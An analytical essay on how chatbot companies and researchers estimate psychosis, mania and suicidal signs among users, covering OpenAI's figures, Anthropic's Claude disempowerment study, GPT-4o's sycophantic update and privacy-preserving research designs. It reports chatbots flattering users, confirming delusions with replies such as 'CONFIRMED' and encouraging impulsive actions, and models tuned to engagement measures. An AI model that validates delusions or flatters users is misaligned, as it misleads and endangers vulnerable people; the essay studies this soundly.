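### Comparing users with the general population

A better comparison is with the share of people who have a psychotic disorder at any given time. Estimates vary, but a typical figure is about 0.4%. OpenAI's 0.07% is less than a fifth of that, which might suggest that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy.

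People with a psychotic disorder may not show signs of it when they use ChatGPT. Many take medication that controls their symptoms, and someone with active delusions may not mention them to a chatbot, particularly if they think it is spying on them. A fair comparison would require knowing what share of people with a disorder reveal symptoms to ChatGPT in an ordinary week, which nobody knows. If the share were 5%, a user base with normal rates of illness would produce a figure of 0.02%, and OpenAI's 0.07% would be more than three times that. If it were 30%, the expected figure would be 0.12%, and 0.07% would look low. The expected figure equals OpenAI's if the share is 17.5%, before any allowance for false alarms.

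The 0.07% also covers mania, which many counts of psychotic disorders include only when it occurs with psychosis. ChatGPT's users also differ in age from the general population.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cites an estimate from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US charity, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a whole year, one age group, and thoughts as well as plans. US household surveys generally find that only 1% to 2% of adults make a suicide plan in a given year.

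If 1.5% of users make a suicide plan each year and all of them tell ChatGPT about it in just one week, about 0.03% of users would do so in an average week. If they wrote about it in five different weeks, the figure would be 0.14%, close to OpenAI's 0.15%. Many people surely never tell a chatbot, so OpenAI's figure may be higher than the survey rate would predict. One possible reason is that OpenAI counts signs of "potential" planning or intent, which is broader than making a plan. The difference could also come from false alarms, a younger user base, suicidal people turning to ChatGPT for help, or some harm from ChatGPT itself. The 0.15% figure is consistent with all of these explanations, which call for very different responses.

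Chatbots could also cause serious harm without changing the published figure. Suppose again that they cause 10,000 extra cases of psychosis a year among a billion users. If OpenAI could detect each case for eight weeks, it would see about 1,500 in any given week, or 0.00015% of users. OpenAI rounds its figure to the nearest 0.01%, which is 100,000 people in a billion. To raise the figure from 0.07% to 0.08%, chatbots would have to cause about 650,000 such cases a year, more than twice the number of first episodes expected without chatbots.

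### "Extremely rare" or 560,000 people a week

OpenAI describes conversations that raise safety concerns, such as those involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, as "extremely rare". Critics instead multiplied OpenAI's percentages by its number of users. Platformer calculated that 560,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that 1.2 million had conversations that indicated plans to harm themselves. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) presents both descriptions.

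OpenAI's description of these cases as rare and the headcount of half a million users a week are both arithmetically correct. "Rare" suits messages better than people, because one in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis or mania, while OpenAI's estimate for users is seven in 10,000. The European Union calls a disease rare if it affects no more than five people in 10,000. The headcount is useful because a company with that many users in possible crisis needs a good way of responding to them, whatever made them ill.

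Some outlets misreported the figures. Health Tech World includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, though OpenAI estimated those separately. Futurism reports that 2.4 million people confide suicidal thoughts, but 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. It also writes that the 560,000 may be experiencing "AI psychosis". Some may be, but OpenAI did not estimate how many had become ill or got worse while using ChatGPT. The 560,000 could include, for example, a woman who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and mentions her voices while asking for a bus timetable.

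Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. The 0.07% covers only users who show signs in a given week, while the larger figure covers everyone who might be susceptible, so the two are compatible. If 10% of users were prone to delusions and all the flagged users came from that group, about one in 143 of them would show signs in a given week.

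In its post, OpenAI calls these numbers an initial analysis that may change materially. According to the Pulitzer Center, it has since said that the estimates "come with uncertainty". News stories that turn 0.07% into an exact number of psychotic users tend to leave out these caveats.

### Steven Adler and the missing comparison

Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024, called the figures a small step. In a *New York Times* essay, condensed in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he criticizes the company for leaving out historical figures that would show whether things had improved. He wants regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and notes that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data regularly.

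OpenAI published before-and-after comparisons only for ChatGPT's replies. It estimated that its October update led to a 65% drop in the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations. In a separate test, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Better replies may well prevent some harm, but without an earlier count of distressed users, nobody outside the company can check whether fewer people are becoming ill. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier warning from Adler that AI companies tend to share information suggesting they are "on top of mental health impacts".

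The most useful period to compare is the spring and summer of 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI withdrew its notoriously flattering GPT-4o update in April, it went back to a version from late March that Altman also considered too sycophantic. Hundreds of millions of people used that version until GPT-5 replaced it in August. OpenAI missed the scale of the problem because it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The 0.07% estimate covers users of the less flattering model that came next. If OpenAI still has conversations from that spring, it could make the comparison Adler wants by running its later detection system on a sample of them.

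If OpenAI used the same system on two dates, its errors would mostly be the same both times, so a change between them would be easier to interpret than a single figure. False alarms would still hide part of the change. In the example with 13% precision, if the number of users with real signs doubled from 100 to 200 per million, the number flagged would rise from 700 to 790, an increase of only 13%.

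The share could also change without anyone becoming more or less ill. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users in the following year, and the newcomers may be older or live in countries where people talk about mental illness differently. If GPT-5 contradicts a user's delusion, he may switch to another company's chatbot, which would lower OpenAI's count without helping him. A chatbot that asks gentle questions might raise the count by getting people to describe symptoms they would otherwise have hidden.

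Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months or a year. OpenAI's later work has focused on ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe replies during long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gave no new estimate of how many users were in crisis. OpenAI also introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. If it used such notes in a future count, it would probably find people it missed in 2025, and the share would rise because detection had improved.

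OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents tests of how well AI models reply in realistic mental health conversations. The research organization Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants and found that newer ones respond much better to users in obvious crisis. Transluce's users were simulated, so its results don't measure how many real users are in crisis.

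In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and under 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Reuters. These figures would be more useful for judging vulnerability if OpenAI also gave the share of teenagers showing signs of distress at each level of use.

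An outside test that month suggested that OpenAI can miss even explicit signs. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents received no alerts. OpenAI replied that many of the tests probably ended before the alerts became active, which can take several hours. The institute's parent organization, Common Sense Media, said some accounts had been linked for long enough. The alerts may not use the same system as the 2025 estimate, so the test is only indirect evidence that the estimate's recall was low.

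In September 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, and 0.07% of one billion is 700,000 people. But the percentage comes from a sample taken in 2025, when people were talking to a different model, so it could now be too high or too low.

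## Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, and the limits that privacy sets

OpenAI published its share of users without saying how often its software was wrong. Three months later Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, released a study of its own users' conversations that included labelling instructions and error checks. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and used software to look for signs that Claude might be distorting what users believed.

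The software found severe potential for distortion in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, about one in 2,100, it found signs that a user had adopted a false belief. It rated the user as severely vulnerable in about one conversation in 300. The 0.076% happens to be close to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, but Anthropic counted conversations rather than people, and its figure mostly measures what Claude said.

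### What counted as distortion

Sharma and colleagues studied what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads people to false beliefs, to moral judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values. The false beliefs, which they call reality distortion, are the part relevant to psychosis.

The study's instructions define severe potential for reality distortion as Claude confirming a delusional belief or supplying made-up information. One example of a moderate case is a user who thinks a neighbour is spying through the television because it clicks and flickers. Claude replies that this is absolutely possible and recommends unplugging it. A psychiatrist would probably worry about that user, but the 0.076% figure counts only severe cases. Moderate cases are about five times as common, at one conversation in 245. They also include conversations in which Claude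 repeatedly told people that their forgetfulness was a core symptom of ADHD.

Some of the severe conversations closely resemble the published cases of chatbot-associated psychosis. Claude answered "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to users who saw technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy, and it agreed with others that they were prophets or "Galactic Commanders". But in the moderate and severe conversations combined, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. A user can be badly misled about that without being psychotic, for example if Claude assures him that his former girlfriend still loves him.

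The 0.048% figure is similarly broad. The software looked for statements such as "you've opened my eyes" and for actions based on a false belief, such as confronting an alleged conspirator. Some of these users believed that dead people were alive and stalking them, while others had false beliefs about property fraud or a romantic interest's hidden feelings. The software checked for actual distortion only in the roughly 7,200 conversations where it had found moderate or severe potential for it, and about 720 of those, or one in ten, showed signs of it.

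### How the software labelled the conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied the 1.5 million conversations using Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models analyze conversations and people see only totals and summaries. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that had little to do with disempowerment, such as requests for help with code, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on seven scales from "none" to "severe".

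To check the ratings, the researchers used conversations that a person could read because users had shared them with Anthropic by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. One person rated 50 of these on all seven scales, and Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time. It was within one level 96% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

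The exact boundary between moderate and severe matters because moderate cases far outnumber severe ones. If Opus wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate conversations as severe, that would add about 600 conversations, more than half of the roughly 1,140 used to calculate the 0.076% figure. The screening step probably caused little error by comparison, since in a separate test it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full system would have rated moderate or severe on any scale.

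The evidence for the 0.048% is weaker. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the instructions until the software's classifications matched their own on a handful of real examples. They argue that software prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious mistakes as they searched for those examples. That probably rules out a very high error rate, but a modest one would still make the figure unreliable. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of the 7,200 conversations it checked, about half of the 720 it flagged would be false alarms. The published 95% interval, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for sampling error.

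Sharma and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, because many people who act on a false belief never mention it to Claude. They may be right, but false alarms inflate the estimate, and nobody knows whether they outnumber the unreported cases.

### Vulnerable users

"Severe vulnerability" in this study means an acute crisis or a severely reduced ability to cope. The software applied the label to people with suicidal thoughts and to people facing violence at home, bereavement or financial collapse. The label therefore describes how badly someone's life is going rather than how prone they are to psychosis.

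The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the software found moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment. Where it found that potential, signs of actual disempowerment were also more common among vulnerable users. But these signs were more strongly associated with emotional attachment to Claude and with treating it as an authority than with vulnerability. Some users, for example, called Claude "Master" and asked its permission to eat or sleep.

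These associations are hard to interpret because the same model judged both how vulnerable the user was and whether the user was being misled, from the same text. A user who writes that his family is poisoning him will seem to be in crisis, and Claude can confirm a delusion only if the user voices one. Some association would therefore appear even if vulnerable people were no easier to mislead than anyone else. Subject matter adds to the association, because around 40% of the conversations involved software development, in which people rarely mention distress and Claude has little chance to endorse a delusion. A fairer test would compare vulnerable and stable users who brought Claude the same kind of problem.

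### Conversations are not people

Suppose a chatbot has a million users who hold ten million conversations a week, and 0.048% of those conversations, or 4,800, show actual distortion. The table shows how many people could have had those 4,800 conversations.

| Distorted conversations per affected user each week | People affected | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 | 0.48% |
| 5 | 960 | 0.096% |
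| 20 | 240 | 0.024% |

The share of users could be ten times the share of conversations or half of it. Some people also start a new conversation for every question, while others keep a single conversation going for weeks, and Anthropic would count a whole breakdown in one of those long conversations only once. The percentage would also fall if programmers started using Claude more, because their conversations would add to the total.

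The transcripts also don't show what happens after the user stops typing. Two people might tell Claude one night that "the puzzle pieces are fitting together". One sleeps, feels foolish in the morning and never returns to the subject, while the other stays up, confronts a neighbour and goes to hospital, where she has no phone. Both conversations end in the same way. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it cannot directly confirm harm because it sees only "snapshots".

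User ratings don't supply the missing information. Among conversations that users had rated, those with signs of actual reality distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted gave lower ratings, but people who had adopted a false belief mostly still rated their conversations favorably.

### The four days of GPT-4o's sycophantic update

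Sharma and colleagues could not follow the same users through a change of model, which would have been more informative, partly because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Instead, they looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But different people rate conversations in different months, and the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed.

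OpenAI has a better opportunity to study these harms if it has kept its records. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

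This is a natural experiment, an event that changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. Users did not choose the update, and OpenAI had not announced it prominently. The company could run the same detection system on conversations from before, during and after those days, and count how many of the same users showed signs of delusion or mania in each period. If flattery quickly makes such signs worse, the count should rise on the Friday and fall by the Tuesday. Growth in chatbot use, which makes the timing of the Vanderbilt cases hard to interpret, could not produce a rise and fall within a week.

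The experiment has several weaknesses. Four days is too short for most psychoses to develop, so finding no increase would not show that months of flattery are safe. The version used before and after the update was also rather sycophantic, which would make the difference smaller. The update covered a weekend, when people use ChatGPT differently, and the obvious comparison, the weekend before, was Easter. Screenshots of the update's replies also went viral, so some users may have typed in delusional ideas just to see whether ChatGPT would agree, and software would struggle to tell them from people who meant it.

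Hospital records would help little over so short a period. At the pooled rate from Jongsma and colleagues, about 1,460 of the 500 million users would have had a first episode of psychosis in those four days anyway. A 20% increase would have added about 290 cases, spread across most of the world's health systems.

OpenAI seems to make similar comparisons for other purposes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model in June 2025 because the company's software was flagging more content.

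Removing a model can also cause distress. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared users' posts from before and after the companion app Replika restricted erotic role-play. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. The starting count was very small, and upset users had more reason to post. Increased distress after a company withdraws a flattering model also doesn't show that the flattery was good for users.

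Researchers could also study the effects of OpenAI's final retirement of GPT-4o, which the company set for 13 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still using the model every day. They had kept using it after newer models came out, so they were probably unusually attached to it, and findings about them might not apply to other users.

### Giving different users different models

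Companies can avoid many of these problems by choosing at random who gets a new model first. Everyone would get it in the end, but for a few weeks two otherwise similar groups would be using different versions. Easter, news coverage and the seasons would affect both groups equally.

OpenAI ran such a test on a small number of users before the April update. The test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, and the results were good. The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at ChatGPT. Someone who is becoming manic may well return to a chatbot more often, so a model that made people ill could look like an improvement by that measure.

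A test for rare harms would need different measures and many more people. The number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of people with the outcome under the old model and *p*₂ the share under the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose the outcome is OpenAI's weekly 0.07%, and the new model raises it by 20%, to 0.084%. Then

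*n* = 7.84 × 0.00154 / 0.00014² = about 616,000 people in each group.

First episodes of psychosis occur at a pooled rate of 26.6 per 100,000 people a year. Detecting a 20% rise in that rate requires following about 1.6 million people in each group for a year.

| Increase to detect | Users showing signs in a week (0.07%) | First episodes in a year (0.0266%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.35 million | 6.2 million |
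| 20% | 616,000 | 1.6 million |
| 50% | 112,000 | 295,000 |
| 100% | 34,000 | 88,000 |

The left-hand numbers apply only if the software makes no mistakes. If half of the users it flags are false alarms, a 20% rise in real signs looks like a 10% rise, and the company needs 2.35 million people per group instead of 616,000. Detecting one extra first episode per 100,000 users a year would take more than 40 million people per group. No university could recruit that many, but ChatGPT has more than a billion users.

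Companies already release models in stages, so randomizing the order would add little risk if they had good reason to think both versions safe. They could not ethically release a version they expected to be harmful just to measure the damage. They would also need to decide in advance how large a difference would make them stop.

### Linking chats to diagnoses

The right-hand column of the table requires diagnoses, which a chatbot company doesn't have, but it could ask users for permission to link their accounts to their health records. A separate organization would match the two, remove the names, and give researchers the date of any diagnosis, along with each person's hours of use and the model they were using. The researchers would not need to see any messages.

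Two projects offer modest precedents, though neither involved hospital diagnoses. In its privacy terms for interview studies, Anthropic says it may combine participants' answers with summaries of how they use Claude. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined data from ChatGPT with a controlled experiment, and found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes. The researchers could not tell whether longer use caused the worse outcomes or the reverse.

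To detect a 20% rise in first episodes, researchers would need 3.2 million consenting users across the two groups. If one in 20 people agreed, researchers would have to ask 65 million. Denmark has excellent health records but only about six million people, so even there a study could detect only large effects, such as a doubling. Detecting a doubling would require about 177,000 people.

Asking for consent also changes who takes part. A man who is starting to suspect that technology companies are watching him will probably refuse. In a randomized release, such refusals wouldn't bias the comparison if people consented before the company assigned them a model, but the results might not apply to people like him.

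### What the law and the deletion schedule allow

European data protection law gives health information special protection, which would almost certainly cover a label such as "probable mania" even if software had guessed it from someone's messages. A company generally needs the person's explicit consent or a specific legal basis, such as one for scientific research, to use such information. In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to hospitals and insurers but usually not to chatbot companies. A hospital would still need the patient's authorization, or a waiver from a review board, before giving researchers identifiable records to link with chat logs.

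Deleting conversations protects users' privacy but removes evidence about illnesses that develop slowly. Digital Watch's *Anthropic updates Claude’s policy with new data training choices* reports that Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if users let it train models on them. Otherwise, it deletes them within 30 days unless it has flagged them for legal or policy reasons. If a woman's strange ideas began in March and she was hospitalized in June, the March conversations would usually be gone. Researchers could study only people who had agreed to longer storage, who may differ from other users.

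A company could delete the messages and keep only a weekly score for each user, which would take far less storage and reveal less about people's lives. But a record of who seemed psychotic each week is among the most sensitive data a company could hold, and an employer or a divorce lawyer might find it more useful than the messages.

### Who reads the messages

Checking software labels requires someone to read private conversations. Anthropic avoided this in the main sample by testing its labels on conversations that users had chosen to share, so nobody knows how well the labels work for people who never share one by clicking the thumbs-up button. OpenAI does use human readers to look for dangerous content, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

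A long conversation can identify someone even after names are removed. Anyone who had read about Allan Brooks, for example, would recognize his conversations without his name. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) prepared excerpts for publication from the chats of 18 people who had become delusional. Software replaced names and other identifying details, and eight researchers then searched by hand for any it had missed. They limited the excerpts to about 20 messages because they could not reliably disguise longer ones, even though delusions can take hundreds of messages to develop.

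Publishing only totals protects privacy better, but it hides rare events. Anthropic's tool, now called Anthropic Insights, drops any group with too few people or conversations. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a rate of 0.048% amounts to 120 conversations. Dividing these among three models and four age groups leaves about ten in each group, which the tool might well suppress. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially, according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

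Anthropic made that decision after privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published summaries and failed, although they did link one group of conversations to a popular piece of software. The appendix attributes part of this safety to each study drawing a new random sample. The company says it would reconsider the risks if it ever supported studies that follow people over time, the kind that research on psychosis needs most.

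### Noise and small groups

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee in place of a judgment about what seems anonymous. A method of publishing results is differentially private if adding or removing any one person's data barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results *S*,

P(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(result from *D*′ is in *S*)

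The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When *ε* is 0.1, *e*^*ε* is about 1.105, so one person's presence can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. An employer who saw the published figures would learn almost nothing about whether a particular employee was among the cases.

To achieve this for a count, a company adds random noise, usually from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε*. The noise falls within about 3/*ε* of zero 95% of the time, whether the count is large or small.

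| *ε* | 95% range of the noise | A national total of 2,660 | A subgroup of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3 | 2,657 to 2,663 | 17 to 23 |
| 0.1 | ±30 | 2,630 to 2,690 | −10 to 50 |

At the stronger setting, the noise changes the national total by about 1% at most, which hardly matters. But the subgroup's 20 cases could appear as 50, or as a negative number. If those 20 were teenagers who became psychotic while using one particular model, the noise could easily hide a doubling to 40.

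Each published count uses up some of the privacy protection, so the weaker setting doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a company publishes 52 weekly counts with a total *ε* of 1 for the year, and the same person could appear in all of them. Each count gets an *ε* of about 0.019, which increases the noise to about ±156. A national count in the thousands would still be usable, but a weekly count of teenagers would not.

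### Users who know they are being watched

People may stop mentioning symptoms of psychosis if they think a company is monitoring their chats for them. Suppose the number of users with symptoms rises by 25%, but a fifth of those users keep quiet about them. The company would then count 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.0 times as many cases as before and report no change. People with persecutory delusions are the most likely to keep quiet.

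It is unclear how many users would withhold things from a chatbot if they knew their conversations were monitored. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, note that little research has measured what privacy people expect when they use general chatbots for mental health. Withholding would distort the comparison less in a randomized release, since both groups would know about the monitoring. But someone who no longer dares to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may not tell anyone else either, so monitoring could do harm.

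### What outsiders have been able to study

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of Claude users. According to Anthropic (2026), each team wrote questions for the company's software to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The teams never saw the conversations, and they were free to publish results that embarrassed the company.

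None of the three counted psychological breakdowns. The Oxford team studied how people feel while using Claude and found that they tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. METR sampled from before and after a model release to compare how much time each model saved programmers. Researchers could use the same design to compare signs of mania.

The project's outside teams tested their questions on a public collection of chats that they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories for Claude's users, and nobody could check the mistakes against the private conversations. Anthropic also warns that its software's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems, partly because the software's instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. The lurid summaries in the January study came from an earlier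 version of the same tool, so they deserve some caution too.

To help Transluce test how chatbots treat people in crisis, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their users' chats and sent it anonymous patterns, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce used these patterns to make its 157 simulated users talk more like real people. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

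That is strong evidence that chatbots behave better than they did. It can't tell us how many people became ill, because that depends on two other quantities:

extra cases = people who bring a budding delusion × chance that the chatbot reinforces it × extra risk of illness when it does

Suppose a million people bring such an idea to a chatbot each year, and the chance of reinforcement falls from 75% to 15%. If reinforcement makes one person in 1,000 ill who would otherwise have stayed well, extra cases fall from 750 to 150 per year. If it makes one in ten ill, they fall from 75,000 to 15,000, and if it makes nobody ill, there are no extra cases at either rate. Transluce's tests estimate only the chance of reinforcement, and only for a set of users that Transluce designed to include many difficult cases.

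Using real conversations doesn't remove this limitation. Moore, Mock and colleagues replayed parts of their 18 participants' chats to newer models and scored the new replies. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. But when the researchers gave the same messages to GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, its rate was only 50.3%. They had chosen passages where the chatbot had replied badly, and its second attempt was often better. The fair comparison is therefore between 50.3% and 15.6%. That is still a large improvement in replies, but it doesn't measure how many illnesses were prevented.

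Longer chat histories made some behaviour worse. With 350 earlier messages added, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. A company that tests only short conversations could easily miss this.

### Should the law require access?

All of this access depended on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, and it can end the programme at any time. An article in Tech Policy Press blames much of the ignorance about AI and mental health on the companies' "intentional opacity". Morrin and colleagues want researchers to track harms as they happen and relate them to model releases and updates. Outsiders can't do this unless companies at least disclose who was using which version and when. A company being sued also has an obvious reason not to search too thoroughly for harm.

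The case for privacy is also strong. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and most of them never agreed to take part in research. Each extra copy of their messages is one more that someone could steal or a court could demand. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a US digital-rights group, supports giving researchers access to chat logs but warns of significant privacy risks. It suggests using differential privacy and "clean rooms" (secure systems where researchers can analyse data without taking it away), and it wants lawmakers to let companies test such methods.

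The two sides conflict most over transcripts, but outsiders mostly don't need them for the most useful studies of excess harm. A law could require companies to randomize the order in which users receive major releases, record who received which model, and publish how many people in each group their software flagged. Independent clinicians could check the software's accuracy on conversations from users who consented. Linking accounts to medical records should also require consent, even though that would make the studies smaller and slower.

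A regulator with such powers could start with GPT-4o's April update. If OpenAI still has the conversations, it could calculate the percentage of users flagged on each day from 14 April to 11 May 2025. Those 28 percentages would not identify anyone.

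## Ontario's psychosis records and what a whole population could reveal

Ontario's public health insurance covers almost everyone in the province, so its records can show whether psychosis is becoming more common there without help from a chatbot company. In February 2026, Daniel Myran, a researcher at the University of Ottawa, and colleagues published a study that used those records to follow 12.2 million people born between 1960 and 2009, of whom 152,587 were diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

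Among people aged 14 to 20, the yearly rate of new diagnoses rose by 60%, from 62.5 per 100,000 in 1997 to 99.7 in 2023, as McDonald reports in *Psychosis rates may be climbing among younger generations*. ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period, and the data end more than four months before OpenAI released GPT-4o. Rates had begun to climb with people born in the 1980s. The study therefore can't test whether chatbots cause psychosis, but it shows that the base rate among young people was already rising before ChatGPT was released.

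### Why the youth rate rose

Myran calls substance use, including cannabis, stimulants, hallucinogens and synthetic drugs, a leading possibility. The researchers also suggest older parents, stress linked to money and migration, and some negative childhood experiences, all of which have become more common in recent generations.

Earlier diagnosis may explain part of the rise, as Myran acknowledges in the University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis*. If doctors now recognize at 19 an illness they would once have recognized at 24, the teenage rate goes up and the adult rate goes down without any increase in the number of people who become ill. Adult rates in Ontario did fall, by 32.6% to 62.0% at ages 21 to 50 depending on the age group, according to Liu in *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts*. But HealthDay's *Incidence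 of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* describes rates at those ages as stable or declining.

Following each generation to age 30 helps to separate earlier diagnosis from extra illness. People born in 1990–1994 were 74.1% more likely than those born in 1975–1979 to have a diagnosis by age 20, but only 37.5% more likely by age 30. Earlier diagnosis would shrink the relative gap in this way. But the absolute gap grew, from about 0.2 percentage points at age 20 to 0.36 at age 30 (1.32% versus 0.96%). If doctors were only making the same diagnoses sooner, that gap should have been narrowing by then.

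Some of the fall among adults may come from the records beginning only in 1992. A man who had a psychotic episode in 1983, recovered, and next saw a doctor about it in 1998 would look like a new patient. By 2023 the records went back three decades, so researchers would make few such mistakes.

The type of diagnosis matters when looking for chatbot cases in these data. Psychosis that doesn't clearly fit a more specific diagnosis is labeled "psychosis not otherwise specified". The rate of this diagnosis was 2.89 times as high for people born in 2000–2004 as for those born in 1975–1979, while the rate of schizophrenia and the related schizoaffective disorder was 1.32 times as high. A first breakdown after weeks of chatbot use would probably get the vaguer label, which was already growing faster. The study also left out psychosis that occurs as part of a mood disorder. Among the Vanderbilt patients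 whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened, a quarter had bipolar disorder, and a count like Ontario's would miss many people like them.

Other countries' trends are a poor guide to Ontario's. *A comparison of the cumulative incidence and early risk factors* found that 1.01% of people born in northern Finland in 1966 had developed a psychosis by age 27, compared with 1.90% of those born in 1986. Kiadaliri, Osooli and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal trends of psychiatric disorders incidence by sex, education and immigration status*, found that first diagnoses of schizophrenia and acute psychosis in Sweden at ages 25 to 61 fell by an average of 5.7% a year between 2004 and 2019, or almost 60% in total. An analyst who expected Ontario's teenagers to follow the Swedish trend would find a large excess of cases in almost any year, whether or not chatbots had any effect.

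### How large an excess would be visible

The rise in Ontario's youth rate works out at

(99.7 / 62.5)^(1/26) − 1 = 1.8% a year,

or about 1.8 more diagnoses per 100,000 in the year after 2023. The Astral Codex Ten survey gave a strict estimate of 1 case per 100,000 people a year and a loose one of 10. If chatbots added 1 diagnosis per 100,000, the excess would be smaller than one ordinary year's change. An excess of 10 would be more than five years' growth arriving at once, which would be hard to miss if all those people received a diagnosis.

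Many of these people wouldn't count as new cases of psychosis. Of the 60 cases Alexander classified, 35 involved people who were already psychotic or not clearly psychotic, so an excess of 10 per 100,000 would shrink to about 4 at most.

Chance sets another limit. Ontario has roughly 1.2 million people aged 14 to 20, so a rate of 99.7 means about 1,200 new diagnoses a year. A count of that size typically varies by about 35, or 2.9 per 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting an excess, researchers need it to be about 2.8 times the typical variation:

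smallest detectable excess = 2.8 × √(*λ* / *N*)

Here *λ* is the normal yearly rate and *N* is the number of people followed for a year. For people aged 14 to 20 in Ontario, the smallest detectable excess is about 8 per 100,000. With one year of records, researchers would probably detect an excess of 10 per 100,000 but miss an excess of 4. To detect an excess of 1, they would need 78 million person-years, which is 65 years of data on everyone in that age group.

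That calculation assumes researchers know exactly how many cases to expect, but they don't, and studying more people doesn't solve this. The table shows how the apparent excess in 2025 depends on the growth they assume after 2023. The last two columns use invented rates for 2025, chosen so that the excess is 1 or 10 if growth continued at 1.8%.

| Assumed yearly growth | Expected rate in 2025 | Apparent excess if the rate was 104.3 | Apparent excess if the rate was 113.3 |
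|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 4.6 | 13.6 |
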